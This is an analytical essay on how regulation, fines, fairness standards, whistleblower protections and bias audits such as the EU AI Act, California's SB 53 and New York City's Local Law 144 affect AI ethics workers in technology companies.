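
Ali and colleagues report that interviewees agreed regulation would make executives take AI ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines. A team like James's, which had to justify friction in financial terms, could then set the cost of a fine against the expected revenue.

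How much a fine helps depends on its size and the chance of having to pay it. Under the European Union's AI Act, breaking the rules for "high-risk" systems can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. If its managers put the chance of that at one in a hundred, the expected cost is €3 million, and a profitable launch may still look worthwhile.

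Nobody can be fined yet under the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is therefore too early to tell from Europe whether large fines change what product teams do about bias.

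### Standards, and the option of not using AI

Sienna, a social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies, told Ali that it was hard to win support for fairness work when neither the law nor the research was clear about what it required. Other interviewees struggled to decide what would be a fair mix of demographic groups in the posts an algorithm promotes, or whether a company should release a model that is useful overall but less accurate for some groups. Several thought regulation could guide decisions that individual employees were making for very large numbers of people.

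Questions about fairness are partly political, and a legislature has a better claim to answer them than an employee on the project. A legal standard would also strengthen an ethics worker's case against a launch, since a product manager could no longer dismiss the objection as one colleague's opinion. But legislators disagree about fairness too, and may pass a vague standard because they can't agree on a specific one.

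The brief also says government policy could help ethics workers limit the spread of AI to new uses that raise major concerns. It bases this on the interviewees' example of a feature that should not have used AI at all. The most direct legal tool is a ban. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, so an ethics worker in Europe reviewing such a product can cite the law. But a ban covers only uses lawmakers have already thought of, and the brief is concerned with new ones. A general duty to justify using AI would cover those, though the brief does not propose one.

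### Does regulation strengthen ethics workers?

The Stanford interviewees predicted that regulation would help them. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) come closer to testing that prediction. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight US-based technology companies and asked how these workers got product teams to make changes. They concluded that the most effective tactic was to present a problem as a matter of regulatory readiness. Some companies had created whole teams to document models or to make advertising delivery fairer because of existing or expected laws. One participant recommended using the legal department as arbitrator, since a single lawyer who cited a regulation could override "any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

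This supports the interviewees' forecast well because it describes what people had seen happen. But the authority in that example belongs to the lawyer, and the ethics worker can use it only for problems that the law covers. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that there was "virtually no way" to start work on a problem if it carried no legal risk in the near or medium term and fixing it would clearly hurt the product's results. Another participant had worked on transparency and explainability until the team moved to compliance, and felt that the team now served the business rather than the people who would use its products.

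Regulation therefore helped ethics workers gain support but narrowed the work they did with it. It is hard to tell from these interviews whether they were worse off overall. Some of the neglected work might never have found support without regulation either, and Ahlawat and colleagues did not compare similar companies with and without legal pressure.

In several studies that Deng and colleagues review, practitioners use the same tactic of citing legal risk to justify spending on responsible AI. Companies sometimes write policies and create jobs in anticipation of a law that nobody yet enforces. The tactic works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. The review's comparison between places is rough, but European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others and often credited EU rules, particularly the General Data Protection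 Regulation (GDPR). In all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, privacy came first, and it also has the most established law behind it. This suggests that law shapes what practitioners pay attention to, though national culture may explain part of the difference between Europe and elsewhere, and greater awareness doesn't give practitioners authority.

If companies act largely because they expect rules to take effect, Europe's postponement may slow their preparations well before the new dates arrive. A manager who has seen one deadline move has a reason to put off hiring in case it moves again.

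A second risk is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the procedures a rule requires without changing the decisions the rule was meant to change. Deng and colleagues trace the idea to the law and society scholar Lauren Edelman, who showed that employers responded to ambiguous antidiscrimination law by building human-resources procedures. Courts then treated these procedures as evidence of diligence, even where practices stayed the same. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy. Ahlawat and colleagues give the example of the GDPR, which lets a company process personal data for its "legitimate interests" but defines them only loosely. The company's own lawyers and compliance staff are the first to interpret the term, and regulators and judges may come to accept their interpretation.

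Ahlawat and colleagues also show that formal procedures can be empty. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures joined a high-priority project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." A participant also describes getting a fairness metric into the company's testing platform, then finding that persuading people to act on the results was a separate problem. Ethics workers generally had much more control over measuring harms than over fixing them, so a law that requires only measurement would strengthen them where they already have the most control.

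Both groups of researchers recommend rules that apply to the decision itself. Deng and colleagues want companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. Ahlawat and colleagues want more specific standards for sensitive areas, written with academics, civil society and industry, and real consequences for breaking them. The brief's general call for regulation would benefit from this detail, since a law could satisfy that call without changing the applied scientist's position.

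### Whistleblower protection

Dave, the Trust and Safety worker who had built his company's program, left partly because he feared retaliation, though his account describes none. He expected that if something went wrong close to a launch or after it, he would be the one who noticed and would "basically need to be the whistleblower". He saw no protections in place for him and felt that nobody acknowledged the stress.

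The brief recommends that both companies and governments adopt stronger protections. A company can promise to protect an employee who reports a product that is harmful but legal, whereas whistleblower laws mostly cover illegality or serious danger. But a company's promise is least reliable when the complaint concerns the executives who have to keep it, so there is good reason to want legal protection as well. Deng and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that recommend outside routes for such complaints, but how nonprofits, journalists or other third parties could support these routes remains an open question.

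California's new AI law, SB 53, would probably not protect an ethics worker who reported that her company's hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than others. The law, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for critical safety risks at companies that develop the most powerful models, and only when they report a breach of SB 53 itself or a danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". It defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

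An older statute may protect her better. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any state or federal law, including laws against employment discrimination. As introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, so her report would qualify if the tool broke federal discrimination law. The bill would also protect reports that a company failed to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

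The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But the Act's requirement to examine training data for bias is among the postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, so a company cannot breach it before December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a worker who reports a failure to check for bias would have to rely on another law, such as the GDPR.

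A worker who reports bias is often protected only if the bias is illegal. Someone working on an algorithm that decides whose posts to promote, for example, might have no violation to report because no clear standard exists. The brief's proposals for fairness standards and whistleblower protection therefore depend on each other, since without legal standards for fairness, stronger whistleblower laws will mostly protect people who report other problems.

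Even good legal protection would have solved only part of Dave's problem, because it would not have given him the seniority to stop a launch. An ethics worker may also find it very hard to prove that her company passed her over for promotion as punishment.

### The warning about uniform rules

Ali and her co-authors warn that a "one-size-fits-all" approach could make matters worse. Their first example, from the interviews, is a law requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users. Such a law would create large new stores of sensitive data. But a company that does not know which groups people belong to cannot directly measure whether it treats those groups equally. Ahlawat and colleagues found ethics workers using language, region and zip code as rough substitutes for demographic data. The AI Act permits companies to process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict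 conditions, but does not require every platform to collect it.

The second warning is about governments that try to standardize fairness with technical toolkits and numerical thresholds. On toolkits, the brief links to a 2022 paper by Wong, Madaio and Merrill. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* analyzed 27 sets of tools and guidance for AI ethics. Most treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists, even when their documentation described fairness as a social problem too. They recommended involving affected communities but rarely explained how, and they offered little help with an unwilling manager. This fits the Stanford findings, because engineers need time and permission to use even an excellent toolkit.

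Wong and colleagues' study of 27 toolkits is weaker evidence about government. Technology companies produced 16 of the toolkits, and a government agency produced only one. The brief's phrase about flattening nuance also comes from the study's background discussion of toolkits in general, and Wong and colleagues did not test what happens when a state requires one.

The warning about thresholds rests on *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022). US federal agencies use the four-fifths rule as a guideline in employment cases. They compare the rate at which an employer selects people from each group with the rate for the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "disparate impact", the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended.

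An example shows how the rule works and how an employer can satisfy it without helping anyone. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 36 of 100 from group B.

- The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.36, and 0.36 ÷ 0.50 = 0.72, which is below 0.8.
- If the employer chooses only 45 people from group A, the ratio becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.80, and the employer meets the guideline.
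- If it instead keeps the 50 and chooses 40 from group B, the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80 again.

In the second case, five people from group A lose their places and nobody in group B gains one. In the third, four more people from group B succeed. The ratio is the same in both cases. Watkins and colleagues warn against thinking that removing bias just means altering the data until the ratio is acceptable.

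The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. If an employer accepts 90 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, the ratio is 0.89, above the 0.8 threshold, yet the employer rejects people from group B twice as often. It also ignores sample size. Choosing five of ten from one group and three of ten from another gives 0.6, but a gap that size could easily be chance. Courts therefore give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and Watkins and colleagues stress that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. An employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity.

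Software removed most of these qualifications. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested an 80 percent threshold, and one, Aequitas, labeled any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 "fair" even for measures unrelated to selection rates. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold. Watkins and colleagues came across a data scientist who looked for one there and, finding none, used the 80 percent figure from IBM's toolkit. The engineers in the Stanford study who asked whether the passing score was 80 or 85 percent also wanted a threshold. If a government doesn't set one, engineers may still adopt one from elsewhere.

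This history supports the brief's warning less directly than the link suggests. The federal agencies wrote a cautious guideline for one field, and computer scientists turned it into a general test. The main problem was how others copied the rule, but a government that publishes a simple number should expect people to copy it.

Ali and colleagues ask for legal standards to guide hard trade-offs but warn against the kind of standard that is easiest to follow. These positions are compatible because a standard can specify what a company must examine, what counts as a justification and who decides, and can use a number to start an inquiry rather than end it. US discrimination law works roughly this way. The 0.72 in the example would lead to questions about whether the selection method is necessary and whether a less discriminatory one would do. This is fairer than a fixed pass mark, but it takes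 expertise and leaves the engineer without a guaranteed safe score. The brief does not discuss another drawback, which is that the company has more room to interpret the rule in its own favor, and symbolic compliance begins that way.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried a version of this compromise. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates ratios much like the one above for sex, race and ethnicity, but the law sets no passing score.

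In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot distinguish an employer with no such tool from one that has ignored the law or decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.

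The penalties were also too small and too unlikely to test the interviewees' forecast about fines. They are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. In a 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Researchers have mostly studied employers and auditors under this law, so whether it gave ethics workers more influence is still unknown. The disputed passing threshold would have made little difference to employers that never published an audit.
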